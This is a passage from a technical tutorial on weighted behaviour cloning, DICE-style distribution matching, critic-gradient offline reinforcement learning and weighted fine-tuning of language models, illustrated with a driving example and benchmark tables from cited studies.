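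Here d_E is the expert's distribution of states, and d_μ is the log's. The reward R is high in states the expert visits more often than the logged drivers do, and the KL term keeps d close to d_μ. Ma and colleagues prove that this objective limits the KL divergence of the new policy's state distribution from the expert's.

At the junction, the best solution gives a weight of 1.5 to turning left and to the main road, and 0.5 to turning right and to the track. The weights are now consistent, since 75% of the cars turn left and 75% are on the main road. The method identifies left as the better turn without using any expert actions. It turns left 75% of the time, rather than the expert's 90%, because the KL term penalizes moving away from the log's distribution.

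### Solving the dual problem

We cannot search directly over d, because nobody knows the transition probabilities T. The standard solution is to attach a number V(s) to each state's constraint, as a price for violating it. Collecting terms gives

(1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] + E_d[e(s,a)] − KL(d‖d_μ),

where e(s,a) = R(s) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s). With V fixed, this is the same maximisation that produced the exponential weight, and the best d is the logged distribution multiplied by exp(e) and rescaled to sum to 1. Substituting that back leaves the *dual problem*, which is to choose V to minimise

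(1 − γ) E[V(s₀)] + log E_log[exp(e(s,a))].

This expression needs only starting states and logged entries. Raising V(s) lowers the weight of entries that leave s and raises the weight of entries that arrive there. At the minimum, arrivals and departures balance in every state, which is the flow constraint. The algorithm has three separate stages:

1. Train a classifier on the expert's states and the logged states, and compute R(s) from it.
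2. Train the network V by minimising the dual objective.
3. Compute e for each logged entry, and clone the log with weights proportional to exp(e).

The weight resembles the exponential of an advantage, but V is now whatever function makes the weighted visits consistent, as in relative entropy policy search, rather than the drivers' expected return. The practical version can again give lucky outcomes too much weight, because the formula averages V over possible next states before taking the exponential, while a log usually has only one next state per entry.

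DemoDICE (Kim et al., 2022) also uses the expert's actions. In *CEIL*'s (2023) formulation, it minimises KL(d‖d_E) + α KL(d‖d_μ) over states and actions together. A larger α keeps the result closer to the log. With a classifier on states and actions, the same derivation gives weights proportional to exp(e/(1 + α)), where the values V in e now include the KL terms' common scale.

Ma and colleagues tested SMODICE with one expert run, without its actions, and a log containing at most 200 expert runs among about a million random steps. It came close to expert performance on all four walking and running bodies and did about as well as DemoDICE, which was given the expert's actions. On a kitchen task with a robot arm, DemoDICE's performance collapsed early in training. Plain cloning was also competitive there and in a maze, because the logs contained much competent behaviour. SMODICE could also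 learn from an expert with a different body, and from examples of success alone, such as logged states in which the microwave was correctly placed.

### ValueDICE

An earlier member of the group has no separate classifier. Kostrikov, Nachum and Tompson (2019), in *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching*, start from a formula for the KL divergence between the learner's distribution and the expert's:

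−KL(d_π‖d_E) = min over x of log E_E[exp(x)] − E_π[x].

The last term needs data from the learner's own drives. They remove it by writing x(s,a) as ν(s,a) minus γ times the expected value of ν at the next step, where ν is a new function to learn. When we add this up along the learner's drives, the intermediate values cancel and only the start is left. The objective becomes

log E_E[exp(ν(s,a) − γν(s′,a′))] − (1 − γ) E[ν(s₀,a₀)],

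with a′ and a₀ chosen by the learner. Training alternates between lowering this quantity by changing ν and raising it by changing the policy.

With one expert run per task, ValueDICE usually did as well as or better than the best earlier method that trains by interacting with the environment. It also beat plain cloning when both were trained offline, without that interaction. With ten runs, plain cloning matched the expert's performance too. The offline advantage over cloning has a simpler explanation than distribution matching. In *Rethinking ValueDice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) show that the offline version can reduce to plain cloning, and that cloning with weight decay, a penalty on large network parameters, nearly matches it. They also found that ValueDICE fails when steps are missing from the expert's runs. So a well-regularised clone is the first thing to try for someone with only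 a small set of good drives. The DICE methods are more useful when there is also a large mixed log.

### Scores in place of density ratios

Some methods use a classifier to score entries without estimating a density ratio. Xu and colleagues (2022) introduced *discriminator-weighted* cloning, in which the classifier also takes as input the probability that the current policy assigns to the logged action, and the two networks train together. Li and colleagues (2023) note that the classifier's output then no longer corresponds to the density ratio.

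Any such score has to account for the good driving in the unlabelled log. Training labels every logged entry "not expert", so a classifier that fits those labels too well rejects the log's best drives. *Positive-unlabelled learning* corrects for this. If we believe 25% of the log is good, we use the expert's drives to estimate how much those good entries add to the loss, then subtract that amount.

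Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, use the corrected score as a reward and train a critic and a policy with critic-regularised regression. To reduce overfitting, they train the reward model on only half of the unlabelled log. On a simulated arm that slides a block, with 189 demonstrations among 8,000 runs, their method scored 214, compared with 181 for cloning the demonstrations, 103 for cloning everything and 312 for the same algorithm with true rewards. Giving every demonstration a reward of 1 and every other entry 0 scored only 58. On a walking task, doubling the log with poor runs left their method's score at about 830, while the score for cloning everything fell from 396 to 248. Poor runs did lower their method's score on a running humanoid, from 349 to 254.

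Resemblance to the expert is a strict standard when there are few expert drives. A decent driver's action may differ from the expert's and still be better than a half-trained policy's. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares each logged action with what the current policy would do. Its network takes a state and two actions and outputs the probability that the first action is better. The network learns to rank expert actions above the policy's, and any logged or policy action above a random one. A logged action's weight is the probability that it is better than the policy's if that probability exceeds one half, and zero otherwise. After each policy update, the method also adjusts the network in the direction that would have made the updated policy fit the expert's drives better.

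They gave every method one labelled expert run and an unlabelled log with 400 more expert runs and varying numbers of weaker ones. Scores are averages over four simulated bodies, with 100 for the expert:

| Method | 100 weaker runs | 400 weaker runs | 1,600 weaker runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 98.4 | 89.3 | 71.0 |
| DemoDICE | 98.8 | 84.5 | 70.0 |
| Discriminator-weighted cloning | 65.6 | 67.5 | 75.7 |
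| Importance-weighted cloning | 97.5 | 96.4 | 77.3 |
| Action ranking | 99.0 | 97.5 | 93.2 |

Plain cloning worked well without correction when four fifths of the log was good. The ranker had a large lead only when four fifths was weak. It still scored 87.8 without the extra adjustment, but 58.6 with the adjustment alone. The results behind the averages varied widely by task. Discriminator-weighted cloning was the best method on the four-legged body in the hardest test, but it did badly on the humanoid.

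The term "advantage" overstates what the ranker can learn from its training. At the edge of the road, holding the wheel straight and steering back both beat turning it at random, so comparison with random turning does not separate careless drivers from careful ones. The ranker has to learn that distinction from the single expert run. The experiment also only partly tests the main argument for the method, because every log contained 400 expert runs. A log of merely decent drivers would be a better test.

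### Weighting whole drives

If the log has rewards and good drives are rare, we can weight each drive as a unit. Hong, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting*, choose weights wᵢ that maximise the average return Gᵢ while staying spread out:

Σᵢ wᵢGᵢ − (1/β) Σᵢ wᵢ log wᵢ.

The solution weights each drive in proportion to exp(βGᵢ), where Gᵢ is the drive's return, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. If the starting state varies, its expected return is subtracted first so that drives with an easy start do not get extra weight. Every entry in a drive has the same weight, so each state stays with the actions that led to it. The weighted log is a real mixture of drivers, and it satisfies the flow constraint without solving a dual problem.

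Suppose 10 of 1,000 drives are perfect and the rest score zero. With β = 10, the ten good drives get 99.6% of the weight, whereas keeping the top 10% of the log would include 90 bad drives. Hong and colleagues found the same weakness in filtering when they tested logs that mixed 1%, 5%, 10% or 50% of good runs with random ones. When only 1% of the runs were good, keeping the top 10% did worse than no filtering. With weighting, algorithms trained on logs with 5–10% good runs matched their performance on purely expert data. On 30 ordinary benchmark logs, weighting made little difference to the offline reinforcement learning methods but helped plain cloning a lot.

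The method needs complete drives, and its theory requires a deterministic environment. The method still beat uniform sampling on several control tasks with random outcomes, but it would fail on a log full of lucky overtakes. With only ten good drives, the effective sample size is also still about ten.

### Weighting by how often a state occurs in operation

A mix of states chosen for convenience can also be wrong. Izquierdo Gómez and colleagues could get the right action for any state from the power converter's controller, so they drew their training inputs evenly from the whole operating range. Many of those combinations of voltage and current rarely occur in use, but their very small network had to use some of its limited capacity to fit them.

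One run of the original controller on the real converter produced 100,000 measurements. *Kernel density estimation*, which places a small bell curve on each measurement and adds the curves up, was used to estimate how common each region was. The training inputs were evenly spread, so the density ratio was proportional to this estimate and no classifier was needed. Dividing by the largest value kept every weight at or below 1. Wider bell curves spread the weight over more of the range.

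On the hardware, the weighted network's voltage error was 0.62, against 0.85 for the unweighted network and 0.59 for the controller both imitated. Networks trained only on the recorded measurements could not keep the converter within its limits, so the rare states were worth keeping at a low weight. In a test that began with no load, the weighted network had a relatively large error until the researchers connected one, because they had computed the weights for a converter with a load.

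### States that are missing from the log

The converter study had a right answer for every state, which a driving log lacks. If no driver ever drove onto the gravel, and the new policy ends up there in 30% of drives, the density ratio would be 0.3 divided by zero. Even an enormous weight wouldn't help, because the log would have no gravel entries to multiply. The theory behind SMODICE therefore assumes that the log contains every state the expert visits.

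States that the log barely covers also cause trouble. If one driver in 1,000 touched the gravel, a weight of 300 makes that driver's few seconds there count as much as 300 ordinary drives, whether or not the driver knew how to get off it. *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings* (2026) notes more generally that density ratios become ill-conditioned when the log hardly overlaps with the expert's behaviour, meaning a small error in the data can change them greatly.

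With an expert set, one can measure part of the gap. Exact density ratios average 1 over the log if the log covers everything the expert does. If the expert spends 20% of the time in states and actions that the log lacks, they average 0.8. Many programs rescale the weights to average 1, which hides this shortfall. A more direct check is to train the classifier against the mixed log alone and apply it to expert drives held out from training. Entries with c close to 1 are situations that the log hardly contains and that are worth recording more of. The check cannot detect states that only the new policy would reach, since neither dataset contains them.

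## Weighted cloning compared with its alternatives

Weighted cloning uses a critic only to decide how strongly to copy each logged action, whereas many other offline methods let the critic change the policy's actions directly. In an early comparison that favoured weighting, Peng and colleagues trained TD3 and soft actor-critic, two critic-based methods meant for learners that keep collecting data, on fixed logs. Both performed poorly, and plain cloning often beat them. Their weighted method, advantage-weighted regression, did about as well as BCQ and BEAR, two more complicated methods designed for fixed logs.

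The test favored cloning because all the logs came from trained demonstrators. It also predates a simpler and stronger method, which trains the policy to maximize the critic's value estimates and adds a cloning term to keep it close to the logged actions.

### When a critic is worth training

Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, asked when offline reinforcement learning can beat cloning with the same amount of expert data. The answer depends partly on how many states are *critical*, meaning that only a few of the possible actions lead to a good return. In driving, a junction may be critical because only one turn is right, whereas an empty straight road is not, because many steering angles work equally well.

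Suppose 5 of the 100 decisions in a drive are critical. A mistake at one of them loses 20 steps of reward, and mistakes elsewhere lose nothing. A clone that averages one mistake per drive has a 1% error rate wherever its mistakes fall, but on average it loses 20 steps if they are all on critical decisions, 1 step if they are spread evenly, and nothing if they are all elsewhere. A critic can distinguish these cases, so training can concentrate on the five critical decisions. If nearly every decision is critical, a critic adds little because the policy has to copy the expert everywhere anyway.

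A critic can help even more when the logs are noisy. Kumar and colleagues found that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data can outperform a policy cloned from expert data, especially over long horizons. A likely reason is that noisy logs contain more recoveries. Offline reinforcement learning also had an advantage when rewards were sparse, such as a single reward for arriving.

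A critic can help under these conditions, but many logs do not meet them. In the robot-arm experiments of Mandlekar and colleagues, for example, plain cloning of the experienced operators beat offline reinforcement learning on the can task. Those demonstrations were few and good, so a critic had little bad behaviour to learn from.

### Two ways to use the same critic

A *critic-gradient* method calculates how the critic's estimate would change if the policy's action changed slightly, then moves the action in the direction that raises the estimate. With a cloning term, it maximises the average over the log of

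Q(s, π̄(s)) + α log π(a|s),

where π̄(s) is the policy's average action in state s, a is the logged action, and α sets the strength of the cloning term. A very large α gives plain cloning.

For example, suppose drivers in a bend turn the wheel by 0, 1 or 2 degrees equally often, and the critic predicts a return of 50 − (a − 3)² for an angle of a degrees. The predicted returns for the logged angles are 41, 46 and 49. The policy adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 degree to its average angle. Exponential weights with β = 0.5 give an average of 1.8 degrees, and the average cannot exceed 2 for any β. The critic gradient with α = 0.5 gives an average of 2.6 degrees, which is better than anything the drivers did if the critic is right. But if any angle above 2.5 takes the car over a kerb, the critic could not have learned this from the log, because no driver turned that far.

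### A comparison of 15,488 training runs

*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods with the same critics, along with a third method in which a plain clone proposes several actions and the policy takes the one with the highest estimated value. The study covered 15,488 training runs in 16 settings, made up of eight simulated environments with two kinds of critic in each. Each critic finished training before any policy used it, so differences between the policies could not affect the critic.

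The critic-gradient method matched or outperformed weighted cloning in 15 of the 16 settings. The table gives the scores with critics from implicit Q-learning, averaged over different amounts of training data.

| Environment and source of the log | Weighted cloning | Critic gradient with cloning term | Best of several proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory program | 99 | 191 | 140 |
| Running cheetah, exploratory program | 71 | 101 | 77 |
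| Four-legged robot in a maze, any goal | 51 | 58 | 58 |
| Four-legged robot in a maze, one goal | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Robot arm in a kitchen | 80 | 86 | 75 |
| Walker, partly trained policy | 73 | 81 | 68 |
| Hopper, partly trained policy | 53 | 52 | 43 |
| Robot arm using camera images | 23 | 20 | 14 |

The camera-based arm is the only exception, since Park and colleagues count the hopper scores as a tie. They also varied the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately. In the maze with any goal, extra critic data hardly helped weighted cloning at any temperature, while the critic-gradient method could benefit from more data for either the critic or the policy. They recommend always using the critic gradient with a cloning term instead of weighted cloning.

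That advice is too general, because the critic gradient's advantage over weighted cloning depends heavily on the log. The exploratory programs collected varied data without attempting the task, so their logs contain few good actions. On those logs, the critic gradient scored 42% to 105% more than weighted cloning, depending on the body and the critic. On the kitchen log and the two logs from partly trained policies, its lead never exceeded 11%.

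The researchers also tuned each method separately for every amount of data, using its results in the simulator. Someone with only a log has to choose α without those results. If α is too low, the critic's errors may lead the policy to choose actions that nobody tried.

### Why weighted cloning fell behind

Park and colleagues give three possible reasons. One is that a weighted clone's actions stay within the range of the logged ones, as with the 2-degree limit in the bend. On the exploratory walker log, the weighted policy's actions clustered near zero, while the critic-gradient policy's actions were more spread out.

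This can explain only part of the gap. Choosing the best of a clone's proposals also keeps the policy mostly within the logged range, yet it raised the walker's score from 99 to 140. About 41 of the 92 points between weighted cloning and the critic gradient therefore came from using the critic better on actions fairly close to the logged ones. The other 51 may have come from moving further from the logged actions.

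Uneven weights also reduce the effective sample size. On the smallest maze log, with 100,000 steps, weighted cloning with β = 3 overfitted severely. The critic gradient avoids this problem because it weights every logged state equally. This explanation for the gap between the methods is most convincing for small logs, since weighted cloning was furthest behind on the exploratory logs, which have 10 million steps, even with the best β. But the effective sample size could still be small there. If only one action in 1,000 is worth copying, 10 million steps contain just 10,000 good examples.

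The remaining reason is that exponential weights are always positive, so training copies even bad actions to some degree. In the extreme case that Kozakowski and colleagues analysed, training produces a plain clone of the logged behaviour.

*OGPO* (Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial test. The researchers improved robot policies through practice, then repeated the training without the updates that make bad actions less likely. Removing these updates made little difference on the square nut and Tool Hang tasks but lowered performance on Transport, a long task for two arms. Negative updates seem to matter most when the starting policy tends to take bad actions that training must correct. When the researchers used exponential weights instead, dropping actions with negative advantages generally helped.

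### Errors in the states the policy reaches

Using the critic better does not eliminate distribution shift. Park and colleagues measured the average squared difference between a policy's action and an expert's over three sets of states: those in the training log, those in a held-out part of the log, and those the policy reached when it acted. They trained policies on logs for six maze, kitchen and robot-hand tasks, then let the policies continue learning through practice.

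In many tasks, practice reduced the error in the states the policy reached, while the errors on logged states stayed flat even as performance improved. Of the three measurements, the error in the states the policy reached predicted performance best.

In another experiment, Park and colleagues isolated the effect by training two plain clones on the same maze log but giving one of them the position in transformed coordinates. The transformation was reversible, so both clones had the same information. One performed much better because it made smaller errors in the states it reached. Their training and held-out errors were almost identical, so held-out loss could not have identified the better clone.

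Wider coverage can therefore be worth some loss of quality. In the maze and a pen-turning task with a robot hand, logs from noisier experts generally produced better policies than logs from cleaner ones. Park and colleagues also improved performance on many tasks by nudging each action along the critic's gradient as the policy ran. That correction depends on the critic being right in unfamiliar states, which cannot be checked from logged data.

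The measurement needs an expert policy that can give an action in any state, so it can't be computed from a log alone. It can also be misleading when several actions are good. If the expert passes a parked car on the left and the policy passes it on the right, the error is large but the drive may be fine.

### Robot demonstrations with a weak critic

Weighted training performed slightly better in a 2026 comparison by Tang and colleagues. They froze a policy that turns an observation and some random numbers into a block of actions, then trained a small network to adjust the random numbers so that the actions came closer to the demonstrated ones. The training gave more weight to demonstrated actions with high advantages.

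Across 12 simulated tasks, the base policy succeeded 54.8% of the time. Weighted training raised this to 62.2%, while a critic-gradient method that started from the same base reached 60.9%. The 1.3-point difference is smaller than the typical variation between training runs, which was over 3 points, so the main result is closer to a tie. However, the weighted method used one β for all tasks, while the researchers tuned the critic-gradient method for each task. Tang and colleagues also had a rule for choosing which saved version of the base policy to freeze. In a separate test with a stronger base, choosing the version that scored best before the adjustment lowered the result by 8.2 points.

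A more controlled test on four robot-hand tasks gives stronger evidence for weighting. The weighted version succeeded 62.2% of the time, coincidentally the same rate as in the earlier test. Giving every action the same weight lowered success to 55.9%, and shuffling the advantages among the actions lowered it to 55.3%, about the same as the untouched policy. Keeping the better half of the actions with equal weights gave 60.2%. Adjusting the random numbers by following the critic's gradient did not improve on the untouched policy.

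The critic had only 10 to 100 demonstrations per task, nearly all by successful experts. That may be enough to rank logged actions but not to predict what happens beyond them. When Tang and colleagues mixed equal numbers of clean and noisy demonstrations, without labeling them for the critic, its estimates gave clean actions 2.25 times the weight of noisy ones on average.

The ranking was less complete on human demonstrations. The researchers marked the flawed steps in 70 recordings of a person guiding a robot to insert a tube. The lower half of each run's advantages contained 71% of the hesitant steps, 64% of the detours and 51% of the jerky movements, the last no better than chance. The reward recorded only success, so the critic could detect wasted time but not rough handling.

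On five tasks with real robots, the weighted policy succeeded in 65 of 100 attempts, compared with 45 for its base policy and 51 and 50 for two critic-gradient methods. Only the improvement over the base policy was statistically significant. In simulation, noise in the demonstrations hurt every method, but weighted training kept the highest success rate as the share of noisy demonstrations grew.

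### Policies that can keep practising

The comparison changes when the policy can practice, because trying an overrated action produces data that corrects the critic. Patil and colleagues compared exponential weights with a clipped policy gradient in this setting.

1. Take a stored state and sample several actions from the current policy.
2. Score each action with the critic and subtract the group's average score.
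3. Raise the probability of actions that scored above average and lower the probability of the others.
4. Stop rewarding further change once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction.

This method needs the critic's scores but not its gradient. Unlike ordinary weighted cloning, it evaluates actions that the current policy proposes, so the policy can move well away from the original demonstrations.

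Applying exponential weights to the flow policies' usual training loss failed on the robot tasks. Applying the weights to the clipped probabilities worked much better but did not reach full success on Tool Hang, and β needed tuning for each task. The unweighted clipped method did better with the same settings across tasks. Passing the critic's gradient back through all the steps of the flow policy often failed completely, so Park and colleagues' critic-gradient recipe does not transfer directly to this kind of policy.

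Patil and colleagues also found that their basic method exploited errors in the critic, even with fresh data. On the square nut task, a policy that used camera images learned well when its critic had the exact positions of the objects, but failed when the critic also used images. Training became more stable when the researchers used several critics and ignored any action that some critics rated above average and others below. Learning from a log of camera images poses the same difficulty, and there is no new data to correct the critic.

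### Searching just beyond the log

Some methods also apply the exponential weights to new actions. *ISEP* (Chen, Zhu and Ji, 2026) modifies implicit Q-learning so that the value network learns partly from actions the policy proposes. A number p between 0 and 1 sets the share of proposed actions. Policy training switches at random between logged and proposed actions and uses exponential weights for both. Switching keeps the policy from averaging two good actions, since the average may be a bad action.

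On nine simulated locomotion logs, this method averaged 84.0 with a Gaussian policy and 91.5 with a flow policy, against 77.0 for implicit Q-learning, so both the policy model and the new actions mattered. Chen and colleagues took the older methods' scores from the original papers, so differences in tuning may explain part of the improvement.

The share of proposed actions has to be moderate. Values of 0.3 and 0.5 worked best, while training diverged on every task at 0.9 or above. Chen and colleagues prove that the value estimate stays at or below the true optimum V\* if

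p ≤ δ / (V_max − V\* + δ),

where V_max is a limit on the critic's estimates and δ is the amount by which the value learned from logged actions falls short of V\*. If no reward exceeds 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, their limit V_max is 200 and V\* is at most 100. A p of 0.3 then requires δ to be at least 43. Few logs are likely to be that poor in every state, so the guarantee probably does not cover the settings that worked best.

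### Choosing from a short menu of actions

The study by Park and colleagues covers only continuous actions. When actions are discrete, such as "left, right or straight", weighted cloning can be used unchanged, but a policy cannot follow the critic's gradient because there are no slightly different actions to move toward. The policy can instead take the action with the highest estimate, although the critic may overrate actions that are rare in the log.

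In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025) applied exponential weights to logs from many related tasks. They trained a transformer to read a few runs from a new task and choose actions without further training. Each training task had too little data to train its own critic, so they trained two more transformers on all the tasks together to estimate an action's advantage from the earlier steps of the same run.

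In one test, the policy had to find a hidden goal on a 10-by-10 grid by choosing among five actions. The actions in the training logs earned less than 30% of the best possible reward on average. On 20 goals not used in training, weighted cloning beat unweighted cloning and was competitive with a model trained on optimal actions.

The researchers built those logs by mixing optimal actions with random ones, so the logs always contained good actions to upweight. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs logs with reasonable rewards. They did not train a critic-gradient method on the same logs, so the results support weighting over plain cloning but do not show how it compares with the other alternatives.

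### Choosing a method

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the critic's training data. A large exploratory log records the results of many different actions, which helps a critic extrapolate beyond the best of them, but few of those actions are worth copying. A few dozen successful demonstrations are well suited to copying but provide little information about other actions. The policy model also matters, because a gradient that works for a simple Gaussian policy may become unstable in a flow policy.

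If both methods are practical, one can train them with the same critic and compare their actions in held-out states. The weighted policy is safer when the critic-gradient policy's predicted gain comes mainly from actions far from any logged one, or when several critics disagree about that gain. A higher predicted return is not enough reason to prefer the critic gradient, because that method favors actions with high predicted returns whether or not the predictions are correct.

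| Situation | Method to try first | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled, consistent demonstrators | Plain cloning | Whether the policy needs memory or wider coverage |
| Few demonstrations, mostly successful but sometimes hesitant | Weighted cloning with bounded weights | Whether high-advantage steps look better to a person |
| Mixed log with many good actions and no safe way to test | Weighted cloning | Effective sample size and lucky outcomes |
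| Large, varied log with few good actions, continuous control and a simple policy | Critic gradient with a cloning term | Whether several critics agree about the new actions |
| Short menu of actions | Weighted cloning, or the highest-rated action among those common in the log | Whether the critic overrates rare actions |
| Diffusion or flow policy with a fixed log | Weighted cloning, or the best of several proposals | Whether the weights change the policy's actions |
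| Policy that can practise safely after cloning | Clipped policy gradient with a critic | Whether actual returns rise with predicted ones |
| No good actions in the important states | New data before any of these methods | Which states and actions are missing |

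## Weighted fine-tuning of language models on recorded text

Supervised fine-tuning, the usual way to adapt a pretrained language model to a task, is behaviour cloning. The model learns to predict a recorded answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time. The state is the question plus the answer so far, the action is the next token, and the log is a collection of written answers. The loss is the same average negative log-probability used to train the driving clone.

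Imitating recorded text is easier than imitating driving in several ways. Each action adds a token to the text, so the dynamics are known and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the model's token probabilities. Tokens come from a finite list, so a clone can match its demonstrator exactly. The model has also been pretrained on a vast amount of text, so it already gives some probability to most sensible continuations. Fine-tuning can therefore improve the model just by changing how often it produces text it could already write.

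Judging individual actions is harder, because the model usually receives one reward at the end of an answer, such as 1 for a correct final number and 0 otherwise. Every token in the answer then has the same return. Distribution shift also remains, because the model continues recorded text during training but continues its own text when it generates an answer.

### Keeping only correct answers

The simplest weighting gives correct answers a weight of 1 and wrong answers a weight of 0. Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that fine-tuning with these weights maximises a lower bound on expected reward. Let π_ref be the policy that generated the answers, R(y) the reward of answer y, and J(π) the expected reward of a new policy π.

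1. Importance weighting gives J(π) = E_ref[(π(y)/π_ref(y)) R(y)], provided that π writes only answers that π_ref could write.
2. For any positive x, x ≥ 1 + log x, with equality only at x = 1.
3. Using this inequality for the ratio gives J(π) ≥ E_ref[R(y) log π(y)] + a constant.

Wrong answers contribute nothing because their R(y) is 0, so only the log-likelihood of the correct answers remains. The bound is exact when π equals π_ref and loosens as π moves away from π_ref.

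Qin and Springenberg illustrate the gap with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 on half of its pulls, and the right lever gives it on every pull. The logged player chooses at random, so two thirds of the successful pulls are on the right. A policy cloned from those successes chooses right two thirds of the time and averages 0.83, compared with 0.75 for the random player. Always pulling right would average 1, but the bound for that policy is minus infinity because it gives zero probability to the logged successes on the left.

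### Importance-weighted fine-tuning

To tighten the bound, Qin and Springenberg introduce another policy q and apply the same inequality to π/q:

J(π) ≥ E_ref[(q(y)/π_ref(y)) R(y) log π(y)] + a constant.

The bound is now exact when π equals q, so q is updated to follow the model as it trains. In the lever example, each complete refit doubles the odds of pulling right, so the probability rises from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9. Failures affect the result even though the model never trains on them, because the left lever makes up a smaller share of the successes than of π_ref's choices.

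The ratio q/π_ref is a product over tokens, so it can become extreme, as the weight of a whole drive can. Qin and Springenberg therefore clip and smooth their weights. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a collapse in effective sample size reliably predicted a collapse in training during reinforcement learning on stale answers.

Qin and Springenberg fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 curated reasoning traces. On the 30-problem AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the weighted model scored 66.7%, against 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of three problems. On the 500-problem MATH500 test, the two scored about the same (94.8% and 94.4%). Their model card adds the first AIME paper of 2025, where the weighted model solved one problem fewer than the ordinary one (53.3% against 60.0%). These results show that the method can compete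 with ordinary fine-tuning, but they are too few to establish an advantage.

### Reward with a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning for language models often maximises the expected reward minus (1/β) KL(π‖π_base), where π_base is the model before training. If we treat a whole answer as one action, this is the single-state problem behind the exponential weight, and it has the same kind of solution:

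π\*(y|x) = π_base(y|x) exp(βR(x,y)) / Z(x), where x is the question.

Weighted cloning approximates this policy using a fixed set of samples. If the recorded answers were sampled from π_base, cloning them with weights exp(βR) gives π\* when data is unlimited and the model can represent π\*. As β grows, the weight of wrong answers relative to correct ones approaches zero, and the method approaches filtered cloning.

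The match fails if somebody else wrote the log. Suppose it has four answers to "What is 12 × 15?", one copy of each, and the base model never writes anything else. With β = 2, the trained policies give each answer these probabilities:

| Recorded answer | Base model | Reward | Plain cloning | Correct only | Exponential weights | KL-penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, usual method | 40% | 1 | 25% | 33% | 32% | 61% |
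| Correct, unusual method | 10% | 1 | 25% | 33% | 32% | 15% |
| Correct number, two errors that cancel | 10% | 1 | 25% | 33% | 32% | 15% |
| Wrong number | 40% | 0 | 25% | 0% | 4% | 8% |

The last two columns differ because the base model writes the usual method four times as often as the unusual one, while the log has one copy of each. If the log were a large sample from the base model, the columns would agree. In either case, the policy copies the cancelling errors as readily as the unusual method, because a reward based on the final number is the same for both.

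Importance-weighted fine-tuning on such a log goes wrong if we mistake the base model for π_ref. All three answers appear equally often among the successes, so the two that are rarer under the base model seem to succeed more often than the usual one. A second complete refit with unclipped weights gives these two 44% each and the usual answer 11%. Qin and Springenberg faced the same uncertainty about π_ref. They could not access the model that wrote their reasoning traces, so they used their own starting model instead. Clipping the weights limits the error this substitution can cause.

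### Weighting answers by advantage

When the log has several answers to each question, their average reward can serve as the baseline. If three of four answers are correct, a correct one has an advantage of 0.25 and, with β = 2, a weight of 1.65. If only one is correct, its advantage is 0.75 and its weight is 4.48. Correct answers to hard questions therefore receive more weight.

But if all four answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and every weight is 1, so the model is trained to imitate them all at full weight. Dropping such questions, or combining the exponential weight with a filter for correctness, is safer.

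Some methods also train the model to make wrong answers less likely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains that removing failures from the log makes training stable, because the objective then has an upper limit. But removing them also keeps the policy closer to the one that wrote the data, which limits progress until the model generates new answers. NVIDIA's page on negative-aware fine-tuning attributes the gap between supervised and reinforcement methods to how well they use wrong answers. That agrees with the lever example, where filtering discarded the information that the left lever often failed.

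*The Quality-Utility Paradox* (2026) found that training on high-reward data can impair the mathematical reasoning of small models. An answer's value for training depends on the model learning from it as well as on the answer's reward.

### Scaling each token by the model's own probability

*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduced *dynamic fine-tuning*, which needs no rewards. With a one-line code change, the method multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token, and treats this multiplier as a constant when computing the gradient.

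If p is the probability the model assigns to a recorded token, the gradient of −log p is −(1/p)∇p. Dynamic fine-tuning multiplies this gradient by p, leaving −∇p, so training raises the average probability of the recorded tokens instead of their average log-probability. For a token with p = 0.1, the size of the gradient with respect to that token's logit falls from 0.90 to 0.09. Wu and colleagues interpret ordinary fine-tuning as reinforcement learning in which the reward for reproducing the recorded answer is multiplied by 1/p. They argue that this factor makes updates unstable when p is small, and that dynamic fine-tuning cancels it.

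The instability argument is weaker than it looks. The factor 1/p appears when we rewrite the loss as an average over answers sampled from the model, but ordinary fine-tuning always uses the recorded answer, and the size of its gradient on the recorded token's logit is 1 − p, which never exceeds 1. The derivation also concerns whole answers, yet weighting by whole-answer probability left the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B about the same (15.92 before training, 15.75 after), while weighting by token probability raised it to 31.58.

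The driving example suggests another explanation. At the edge of the road, where 70% of drivers steered back, log loss is lowest when the clone steers back 70% of the time. Dynamic fine-tuning instead maximises the average probability of the logged choices, which is highest when the clone steers back every time. Favouring the most common choice is useful if most of the log is right and rare choices are mistakes. If most drivers had held straight there, dynamic fine-tuning would favour holding straight.

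Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary fine-tuning | Dynamic fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

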